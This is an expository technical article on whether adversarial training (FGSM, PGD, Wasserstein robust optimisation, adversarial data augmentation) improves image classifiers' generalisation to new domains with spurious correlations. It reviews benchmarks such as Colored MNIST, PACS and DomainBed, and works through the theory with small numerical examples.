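# Adversarial training and out-of-distribution generalisation under spurious correlations

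## Spurious correlations, domain shift and adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a size limit, to make the model's error as large as possible. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers against attackers, who can make a model misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Some have since tried using it to improve classifiers that do well on data like their training data but badly on data from elsewhere, because they rely on features that merely happened to accompany the right answer.

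A common example of a spurious correlation is the background in pictures of cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so a neural network can get most of a training set right by sorting green pictures from beige ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment in which such a network misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image tagger, Clarifai. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows in an Alpine pasture, but for cows at the seaside its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

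Suppose that 90% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the background scores 90% on both the training photographs and held-out photographs from the same source, so the usual test does not reveal the problem. If 90% of the cows instead stand on sand and 90% of the camels on grass, its accuracy falls to 10%, far worse than random guessing. A classifier that used the animal's shape and scored 85% everywhere would have looked worse during training.

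A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as photographs, sketches, or the pictures from one fixed camera. A core feature determines the label in every domain. For a cow, this is roughly the animal's shape. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere, like the grass in pictures of cows. Out-of-distribution generalisation means accuracy on a domain that supplied no training data. Many papers call a domain an "environment" and a core feature an "invariant feature".

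### Correlation shift and diversity shift

The test photographs may show familiar backgrounds with the other animal standing on them, which Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call correlation shift. Or they may show backgrounds that were absent from training, such as snow, which they call diversity shift. Their definitions turn both into numbers. Let $z$ be a value of the non-core features, $p$ its density in training and $q$ its density at test time. Let $S$ be the set of values that occur on one side only, and $T$ the set of values that occur on both. Then

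$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that hardly occur in one of the two domains.

With two backgrounds, the integrals become sums. Suppose grass and sand each make up half of the pictures, both in training and at test time. Cows appear in 90% of the grass pictures and 10% of the sand pictures in training, and these percentages swap at test time. Each background contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 to the sum, so the correlation shift is half of 1.6, or 0.8. Diversity shift is zero because no background is new. If every test picture shows snow instead, diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1 and correlation shift is zero.

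Nobody can observe $z$ directly in a real photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and estimate both quantities on the features it learns. The two estimates trade off against each other. When two domains are very easy to tell apart, as photographs and sketches are, nearly every feature value occurs in only one of them, which leaves little on which to measure correlation shift. Ye and colleagues found this trade-off when they added varying amounts of blue to coloured digits. Even when the estimated correlation shift is zero, the training data may therefore contain many spurious correlations that a classifier will pick up.

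### The two training objectives

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training data, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label, and ERM pools all the training domains. The objective has no term that distinguishes core features from spurious ones, so ERM will use the background if that lowers the average loss.

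Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, write it as

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

For each example, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$, a change to the pixels no larger than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts $f$ to reduce the loss on the changed image, and the two steps alternate for each batch. In the standard form, called per-example adversarial training ("sample-wise" in some papers), every image gets its own $\delta$. The label stays fixed on the assumption that no permitted change could turn a cow into a camel, which is safe for tiny budgets but less obviously so for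 large ones.

Wang and colleagues, like others before them, regard images from a new domain as strongly perturbed versions of the training images, which is why researchers expected adversarial training to carry over to new domains.

Solving the inner maximisation exactly is out of reach for networks of practical size, so training makes do with approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

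$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst perturbation that changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. But the loss of a deep network is curved, so one long step can land at a point with lower loss than another point nearby.

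Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps of a smaller size $\gamma$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \gamma\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the budget. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. PGD finds stronger perturbations than FGSM but takes more computation, since each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times the computation of ERM.

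### What each norm allows

The subscript $p$ in the constraint indicates the norm used to measure the size of $\delta$. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

Take an image of two grey pixels, each with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a budget of 0.1. Under L∞ both pixels may move by 0.1 at once. Under L2, if they move equally, each may move by about 0.07, and under L1 by 0.05. Now suppose that the loss rises at a rate of 3 per unit of brightness in the left pixel and 4 in the right one. The most harmful permitted change is then different for each norm:

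| Norm | What the budget of 0.1 limits | Most harmful change (left, right) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of the two changes | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
| L∞ | Larger of the two changes | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |

An L1 attacker changes only the most sensitive pixel, while an L∞ attacker changes every pixel slightly. The difference between their budgets is much larger on real images. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing each of them by $\varepsilon$ moves the image an L2 distance of about 388$\varepsilon$. A budget therefore gives little indication of how strong a perturbation is unless the norm is also stated.

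### The datasets

Colored MNIST is a clean test of correlation shift because Arjovsky and colleagues set the correlation by hand. The task is to classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They flip 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit scores only 75%. They then colour each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the noisy label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A classifier that uses only colour therefore scores 85% in training and 10% at test time. In their experiments, ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test time, while the same kind of network trained on grey digits scored about 73% on both.

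NICO contains real photographs of animals and vehicles in different surroundings. In the split that Ye and colleagues made, the first training domain has 400 pictures of animals in forests and 10 on snow, and the reverse for vehicles. Beaches follow the same pattern as snow, and grass the same pattern as forests. The test domain reverses the pattern, with 90 animals on snow for every 10 in a forest. Waterbirds creates a similar correlation by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water, and about 95% of the training birds have the background that matches their habitat. Researchers usually report accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the model does worst.

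ImageNet-9 contains images from nine broad ImageNet classes and includes versions with swapped backgrounds. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses two of these versions. Mixed-Same gives each object a background from another image of the same class, and Mixed-Rand gives it one from a random class. Any drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand is a direct sign that the model relies on backgrounds.

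In the other datasets, the differences between domains occur naturally. PACS has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). OfficeHome has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, shown as art, clipart, product pictures and ordinary photographs. VLCS combines photographs of five classes from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007), so its domains differ mainly in who gathered the pictures and how. ObjectNet is only a test set. It shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, and researchers use it to test classifiers trained on ImageNet.

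Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from fixed automatic cameras, so each camera is a domain with its own background. The version in common use has four locations and ten classes. In the original experiments, on a larger set, Beery and colleagues found an error of 19% at locations seen in training and 41% at new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removed most of the background, but the error was still more than twice as high at new locations, which suggests that the background is only part of the problem. Light, camera type and viewing angle also change with location.

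Ye and colleagues measured both shifts on five of these datasets:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Ye and colleagues tried fifteen alternatives to ERM, and none did consistently better than ERM on both groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain, did best on Colored MNIST, with 60.2% against 29.9% for ERM. On NICO, which uses real photographs, IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%, a difference within the error bars.

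### DomainBed and the strength of plain ERM

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, but their inventors had tested them with different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test bed called DomainBed to compare them. It holds out one domain of a dataset, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the held-out domain, then repeats this for every domain. Every method gets 20 random draws of its hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that training does not fit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, so that the error bars would include variation from the random hyperparameter search. With nine methods and seven datasets, the study required training 45,900 networks.

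ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and the best of the eight alternatives reached only 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attributed this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and said the same care might improve the competing methods too. Many earlier papers had compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

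In work from 2025 and 2026, alternatives to ERM still mostly show little or no advantage over it, most clearly where researchers rerun every method themselves. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita for an older method, IB-ERM, but 50.3% when IB-ERM was retrained for the paper. Plain ERM, retrained in the same way, got 49.0%. Using phone motion sensor data rather than images, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative objective that beat ERM significantly overall, and several that did significantly worse in one of its two settings.

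Weak baselines also persist. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% on PACS for ERM and 86.4% for the SAGM method, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.7% from ERM, which removes most of that lead. Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) came first on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, with average gains of 2 to 4 points, when the pretrained part of the network was frozen. When the whole network was trained, on the one PACS split tested, the method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%.

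Some papers report larger gains. On OfficeHome, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 73.5% for its own method and 72.4% for the strongest baseline, MIRO, both well above the 67.5% for ERM in the original DomainBed study. These runs used different set-ups, so some of the gap may come from the training recipe rather than the objective. Even so, as of 2026 some methods do beat ERM, though changing only the objective tends to add a point or two at most, and often nothing.

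### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Each of the 20 hyperparameter draws produces a different model, and how one is selected can determine the result in this field. DomainBed's usual model selection rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. A more favourable rule picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle method and do not accept it as valid benchmarking, because it uses test-domain labels, which a method for unseen domains is supposed to do without. They allow it only as a diagnostic, with one evaluation on the test domain per draw and no early stopping.

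Model selection on the test domain can make a method look much better on Colored MNIST. With selection on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over the three choices of held-out domain. With selection on the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. This one dataset was enough to move IRM from a point behind ERM to slightly ahead in the average over all seven datasets. IRM has a lot to gain from this kind of selection because its settings range from ignoring the penalty to enforcing it strongly.

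Model selection on the training domains fails under correlation shift. On held-out data from the two training domains that Arjovsky and colleagues used, a model that reads only colour scores about 85%, while one that reads only digits can reach 75% at best, so selection will always favour the colour model. Ye and colleagues make the same point and therefore used test-domain selection on Colored MNIST; their figure of 60.2% for IRM relies on it. For NICO they used a compromise, a validation set that follows neither the training nor the test distribution.

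Papers still differ on whether to use test-domain data for model selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) does so and likens this to consulting an oracle. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results with and without test-domain selection, and argues that using it is more realistic because few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain. This is a fair description of deployment, but anyone who has those labelled examples could also train on them, so the fair comparison is with an ERM model that has been given them too.

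## Why robustness to small perturbations was expected to help in new domains

Distributionally robust optimisation gives an exact form to the idea that a new domain is a strongly perturbed version of the training data. ERM minimises the average loss on one distribution, while the robust version minimises the worst average loss over a whole set of them:

$$\min_f \; \max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]$$

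Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the training data, and the maximum is over the ball of distributions $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of it. The average loss on a new domain inside the ball cannot exceed this maximum, so lowering the maximum gives a guarantee for unseen domains. The guarantee is only useful if the domains that matter are in the ball.

### The Wasserstein distance

The distance $W$ here is the Wasserstein distance, the least work that turns one distribution into the other. Let $c(x,x_0)$ be the cost of moving probability from image $x_0$ to image $x$, often the squared straight-line distance. A transport plan $\pi$ pairs up the images of the two distributions, and the distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

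$$W(P,P_0) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x_0)\sim\pi}\big[c(x,x_0)\big]$$

Suppose that each image is a single pixel. Half of the training images have brightness 0.2 and half have 0.6, while in the new domain half have 0.3 and half have 0.7. Moving 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.7 gives an average squared change of 0.1² = 0.01. Moving 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3 gives 0.17. The distance between the domains is the smaller value, 0.01.

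Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, explain why they prefer the Wasserstein distance to alternatives such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The alternatives work well when the possible values stay the same and only their frequencies change, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over images that never occurred in training, as diversity shift requires. When only the images should change, they make the transport cost of changing a label infinite, so a picture of a cow may change but its label remains "cow".

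### From the ball to adversarial training

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks hopeless, but it reduces to a separate search for each training example. Replace the limit $\rho$ by a price $\gamma$ for each unit of transport cost, and maximise the average loss minus the price paid. A transport plan specifies where each training example goes. Both the loss and the cost are averages over these examples, so the best plan simply sends each one to the place that is best for it alone:

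$$\phi_\gamma(x_0,y_0) = \max_{x}\big\{\mathcal{L}(f(x),y_0) - \gamma\, c(x,x_0)\big\}$$

For any price, no distribution in the ball can have an average loss above $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$, because the plan that reaches it costs at most $\rho$. The duality theorem that Sinha and colleagues use states that the best price closes the gap, provided the loss and the cost are continuous:

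$$\max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

One pixel is again enough to check this. Suppose the loss rises by 4 per unit of brightness, moves are measured by squared distance, and $\rho$ = 0.01. With penalty $\gamma$, the best move is 2/$\gamma$, so $\phi_\gamma$ exceeds the ordinary loss by 4/$\gamma$. The sum 0.01$\gamma$ + 4/$\gamma$ is smallest at $\gamma$ = 20, where it equals 0.4. The move is then 0.1, its squared length is 0.01, and the loss rises by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the two sides are equal.

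The worst distribution in the ball thus consists of the training examples, each moved in the direction that increases the loss most. This is almost per-example adversarial training, except that the ball limits how far the examples move on average, while a perturbation budget limits each one separately. In the ball, one image may therefore move far if others stay put. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* that the two are equivalent if the Wasserstein distance measures the largest move instead of the average one. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ then gives the same objective as per-example adversarial training with an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$.

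### WRM

Sinha and colleagues turned the penalised version into a training method, WRM. It perturbs each training example by gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty (15 steps in their experiments), then updates the network on the result. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for networks with the ReLU activation, whose graph has a kink. With a smooth activation and a large enough penalty weight, however, the objective has a single peak and gradient ascent is guaranteed to find it quickly, which is an advantage over PGD. A large weight also keeps the perturbations small, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness.

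They also derive a certificate. With high probability, the worst average loss over a ball around the true distribution is at most $\gamma\rho$, plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$ on the training set, plus an error term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. They concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and omit the error term when plotting the certificate.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, all the methods compared kept at least 99% accuracy on clean test images, and WRM resisted PGD attacks best at small perturbation budgets. With the penalty used, the objective had a single peak for 98% of the training images. At large budgets, WRM loses its guarantee, and it did worse than the other methods. These image experiments measure resistance to attack, and none uses a new domain.

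### Adversarial data augmentation

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, applied the same mathematics to new domains. Their method, ADA, needs only one training domain. It works in rounds:

1. Train the network for a number of steps on the current dataset (100 in the digit experiments).
2. Draw images from the dataset and change each by gradient ascent (15 steps for digits) on its loss minus $\gamma$ times its distance from the starting image.
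3. Add the changed images to the dataset under their old labels, and keep the originals.
4. After $K$ rounds, train on the enlarged dataset.

In step 2, ADA measures the distance between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, not between pixels. Adding colour to a grey digit changes many pixels but not which digit it is. The pixel distance between the two images is therefore large, and a ball defined by pixel distance mostly contains images with faint noise added. Volpi and colleagues hoped that distances between learned features would reflect meaning instead, so that an image could change a lot on the surface and still be close to the original. In a comparison with one round and one value of $\gamma$, the feature distance gave better results on unseen domains than the pixel distance.

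They also showed that when $\gamma$ is large, $\phi_\gamma$ is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the features, divided by $\gamma$. ADA therefore flattens the loss around each training example.

For the digit experiments, they trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on four other collections. With $\gamma$ = 1, the accuracies in per cent were:

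| Test digits | ERM | ADA, 1 round | ADA, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| USPS (handwritten postcodes) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

After four rounds, accuracy rises by 3.5 to 5 points on the three distant collections and falls slightly on USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss to the method being designed for worst-case shifts rather than for similar domains. Because $\gamma$ cannot be tuned without seeing the target domain, they also trained seven models with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident model for each test image. This raised accuracy further, except on USPS.

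The larger experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of simulated street scenes. The task is to label every pixel, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Each network trained on 900 images of one place in one condition, such as a highway at night. With one round of ADA, networks trained on the highway scenes beat ERM in all 50 comparisons. Those trained on the highway at night scored 20.5 on average in a New York-like city, compared with 11.7 for ERM. But a network trained with ADA on that city in spring did worse than ERM in nine of its ten comparisons.

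ADA thus has some successes, but all are under diversity shift. The black background of an MNIST digit does not indicate which digit it is, so a classifier cannot have learned to rely on it, and a photographic background in MNIST-M is new but not misleading.

### A theorem for nearby distributions

Yi and colleagues asked how well any robust model must do on shifted data, however someone trained it. Call a model robust if, averaged over the training images, the largest change in loss within an L∞ distance of $2r$ is at most $\eta$. Their theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\theta$,

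$$\Big|\max_{P:\,W_\infty(P,P_0)\le r} R_P - R_n\Big| \;\le\; \eta + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

$R_P$ is the average loss on the shifted distribution, and $R_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of values in an image, and $D$ is the largest L1 distance between two images. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and continuous, that the images lie in a bounded region, and that the probability of each label given the image is the same in every domain.

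The proof divides the space of images into cells no wider than $r$. A shifted image lies within $r$ of an image that could have come from the training distribution, which in turn lies within $r$ of the actual training images in its cell, so the model must be robust out to $2r$. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating each cell's probability from $n$ examples.

Further results show that if the network can fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly, and the loss has a simple enough shape, then $T$ steps of adversarial training leave an excess loss on the order of $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. However, the constant omitted here is enormous. The paper's models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with $d$ = 3,072, used an L∞ budget of 2/255, so $r$ is 1/255. Even if $D$ is only 1,000, the first term under the root has about 490 million digits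 before it is divided by the 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore supports the claim that more robustness and more data help, but it does not give a usable estimate of the loss.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, at the highest severity. Average accuracy rose from 57.8% with ordinary training to 71.0% with adversarial training using L2 perturbations and 73.8% using L∞ perturbations. The gains were largest for noise and blur. With L∞ training, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 34.8% to 80.2%, but accuracy fell from 67.0% to 41.0% in fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% at low contrast. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog and low contrast shrink the pixel values, which would make the same perturbation budget too large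 relative to them. On ImageNet-C, the equivalent test for ImageNet, L2 training raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3% and also improved accuracy in fog. As the budget increased on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell.

For text, the perturbations were applied to the numerical vectors that represent words inside BERT, a language model, and the gains were smaller. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5% for a model trained on short film reviews by experts and tested on long ones by the public. It raised accuracy from 82.5% to 84.1% for a model trained to judge inferences in telephone conversations and tested on letters. On one sentence-similarity test, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

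Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet, followed by ordinary training on CIFAR-10, also helped a little. It gave 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 69.7% after ordinary pre-training. The theorem for this case adds $2M$ times the total variation distance between the two datasets to the bound. That distance is 1 when the datasets do not overlap, so the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss.

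### Swapping a background

Corruptions such as noise leave an image close to the original, but replacing its background moves it much farther. For example, if a cow fills a quarter of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, replacing the grass around it with sand could change each of the 112,896 background values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would move the image an L2 distance of 0.3 × √112,896, or about 101. On ImageNet, Yi and colleagues trained with an L2 budget of 0.25, which is about 400 times smaller. The L∞ distance would be 0.3, and their L∞ budget was 2/255, about 38 times smaller. The label would stay the same, but the image would be far outside both budgets, so the guarantee does not limit the loss for cows on sand.

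Limiting how far pictures move on average, instead of the furthest any one can move, barely helps. If every background swap moves a picture this far, a ball with a root-mean-square radius of 0.25 allows swaps in about six pictures per million, but the example where the share of cows on grass falls from 90% to 10% requires new backgrounds in at least 80% of the cow pictures.

Using a larger ball does not solve the problem either. Replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass, again changing each value by 0.3, moves the image only about 58, because the animal covers just 37,632 values. This is much less than the new background moved it. Any L2 ball that reaches the cow on sand therefore also contains a camel on grass, which the training objective still labels "cow". A classifier with a low worst-case loss over that ball could not use the animal's shape. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that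 the model's output is almost constant once the robust region covers all the data. They also exclude ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, from their theory because most of the pixels differ.

Measuring distance between features, as ADA does, could in principle correct the shape of the perturbation ball. But the features come from the network being trained, so feature distance helps least with the spurious features that the network relies on most. If the network has learned to tell cows from camels by the background, for example, then grass and sand lie far apart in its last hidden layer, and swapping them counts as a large perturbation. The swap would count as small only if the network already ignored the background.

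Newer methods with guarantees of this kind have the same limitation. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that its method, WERA, is robust within a Wasserstein ball of stated radius around the source data, but the theorem does not show whether a real target domain lies inside that ball.

### When the correlation reverses

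Colored MNIST also breaks the assumption that the label probabilities for a given image stay fixed. This assumption is harmless for cows, because a picture of a cow on sand still shows a cow. But in Colored MNIST a quarter of the labels are noise, and the colour depends on the noisy label. Take an image whose shape and colour both suggest the class 0–4. In the pooled training data, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, the probability that this image has the label 0–4 is

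$$\frac{0.75\times 0.85}{0.75\times 0.85 + 0.25\times 0.15} \approx 0.94$$

In the test domain, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the same formula gives 0.25. The two images are identical, so robustness to pixel changes cannot fix the prediction. Ignoring the colour would help, but the theorem does not require it.

Sinha and colleagues' version, which fixes labels and moves images, can describe this shift, but the distance between the training and test distributions is large. Turning the first into the second requires recolouring 75% of the images in each class. Recolouring a digit moves its strokes from one colour channel to the other, so a fully bright pixel changes by 1, the entire range, and an L∞ ball of that radius contains every possible image.

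Adversarial training might still help under correlation shift, because training on small perturbations could change which features a network learns. But the argument from nearby distributions does not guarantee this or give any reason to expect it.

### A bound that includes the distance to the test domain

Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, do not assume that the test domain is near. They study the adversarial loss in an unseen domain, meaning the loss after an attacker has perturbed the test images there too. Their bound is the sum of

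- the average adversarial loss on the training domains,
- a term for how much the training domains differ from each other,
- the distance from the test domain to the nearest mixture of training domains, and
- terms that shrink with more data and grow with the complexity of the model.

The distance between two domains is the largest difference in adversarial loss that any classifier of the chosen type can have between them. Training can lower the average loss, but it can't change the distance to the test domain, which is fixed by the domains and the type of classifier.

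Colored MNIST shows how much this distance matters. For simplicity, this example omits the perturbations and the sampling terms and measures loss as the share of errors. The nearest mixture is the domain where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour has an error of 0.20 there and 0.90 in the test domain, so the distance is 0.70. The difference between the training domains adds 0.05 to the bound. The colour classifier's average training error is 0.15, so its bound is 0.90, which equals its test error. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape has a bound of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.00, but its test error is only 0.25. The bound is correct for both classifiers, but choosing the one with the lower bound selects the colour classifier, which has the higher test error.

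Their experiments agree with this. Zou and Liu trained on two of the three Colored MNIST domains and tested on the third, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Colour agrees with label in test domain | ERM, clean | ERM, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 | 2.2 | 73.7 | 72.3 |
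| 80% | 72.8 | 5.5 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

In the first two rows, the training data include the domain with the reversed correlation, so colour predicts the label poorly overall. The networks learn the digits, and adversarial training makes them robust. In the last row, the correlation has the same direction in both training domains. The adversarially trained network relies on colour just as the ordinary one does, and the attack makes no difference because a budget of 0.1 is too small to recolour a digit. Model selection on the training domains may also contribute to this reliance on colour, and Zou and Liu ran only one hyperparameter search per method.

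The distance term explains the results better when the shift to the test domain is gradual. On MNIST digits rotated in steps of 15°, adversarially trained networks had about 95% accuracy under attack when the held-out angle was in the middle of the range, and 89% to 91% when it was at either end. On the PACS image dataset, adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 4/255 raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 48.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from the unseen domain from 82.2% to 66.7%.

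Zou and Liu prove another bound for the case where training and test domains are drawn at random from the same pool. This bound has no distance term, but it shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training domains. With three training domains and 95% confidence, one of its terms alone is more than twice the largest possible loss.

Some data from the test domain can help to choose which worst-case shifts to train against. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains against a set of plausible target distributions, using a very small amount of unlabelled target data. It reports gains in target accuracy over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, but only 6.6% on Colored MNIST. This problem is easier than generalising to a domain from which no data is available.

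## How per-example perturbations change reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training can change which features a model uses, which can help or hurt the model even on a new domain far outside the perturbation ball. This effect is hard to analyse in a deep network but easier in a linear model, where the inner maximisation has an exact solution and the weights show directly how much the model relies on each feature. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* and concluded that adversarial training can put weight on spurious features that ordinary training would ignore.

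### The regression model

The model predicts a number $Y$ instead of a class. Each input $X$ is a list of features drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The label is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^*\rangle + W$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of true weights, $\langle X,\theta^*\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the features, and $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights are zero on all spurious features, so a spurious feature correlates with the label only through its correlation with the core features. It adds no information about the label once the core features are known.

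With unlimited data, ERM finds exactly $\theta^*$ and gives the spurious features no weight. Any weight on them after adversarial training therefore comes from the perturbations.

### Deriving the adversarial loss

Suppose training has reached weights $\theta$. An attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, so the adversarial loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

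Let $r = Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$ be the error before the attack. The perturbation $\delta$ changes the error to $r-\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. By Hölder's inequality, $|\langle\delta,\theta\rangle|$ is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and some permitted $\delta$ reaches that limit. The attacker can choose the sign of $\delta$ that makes the error larger in magnitude, so the worst squared error is $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$.

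The norm $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual of the attacker's norm. It is the largest absolute weight under an L1 attack, the ordinary length of the weight vector under an L2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights under an L∞ attack.

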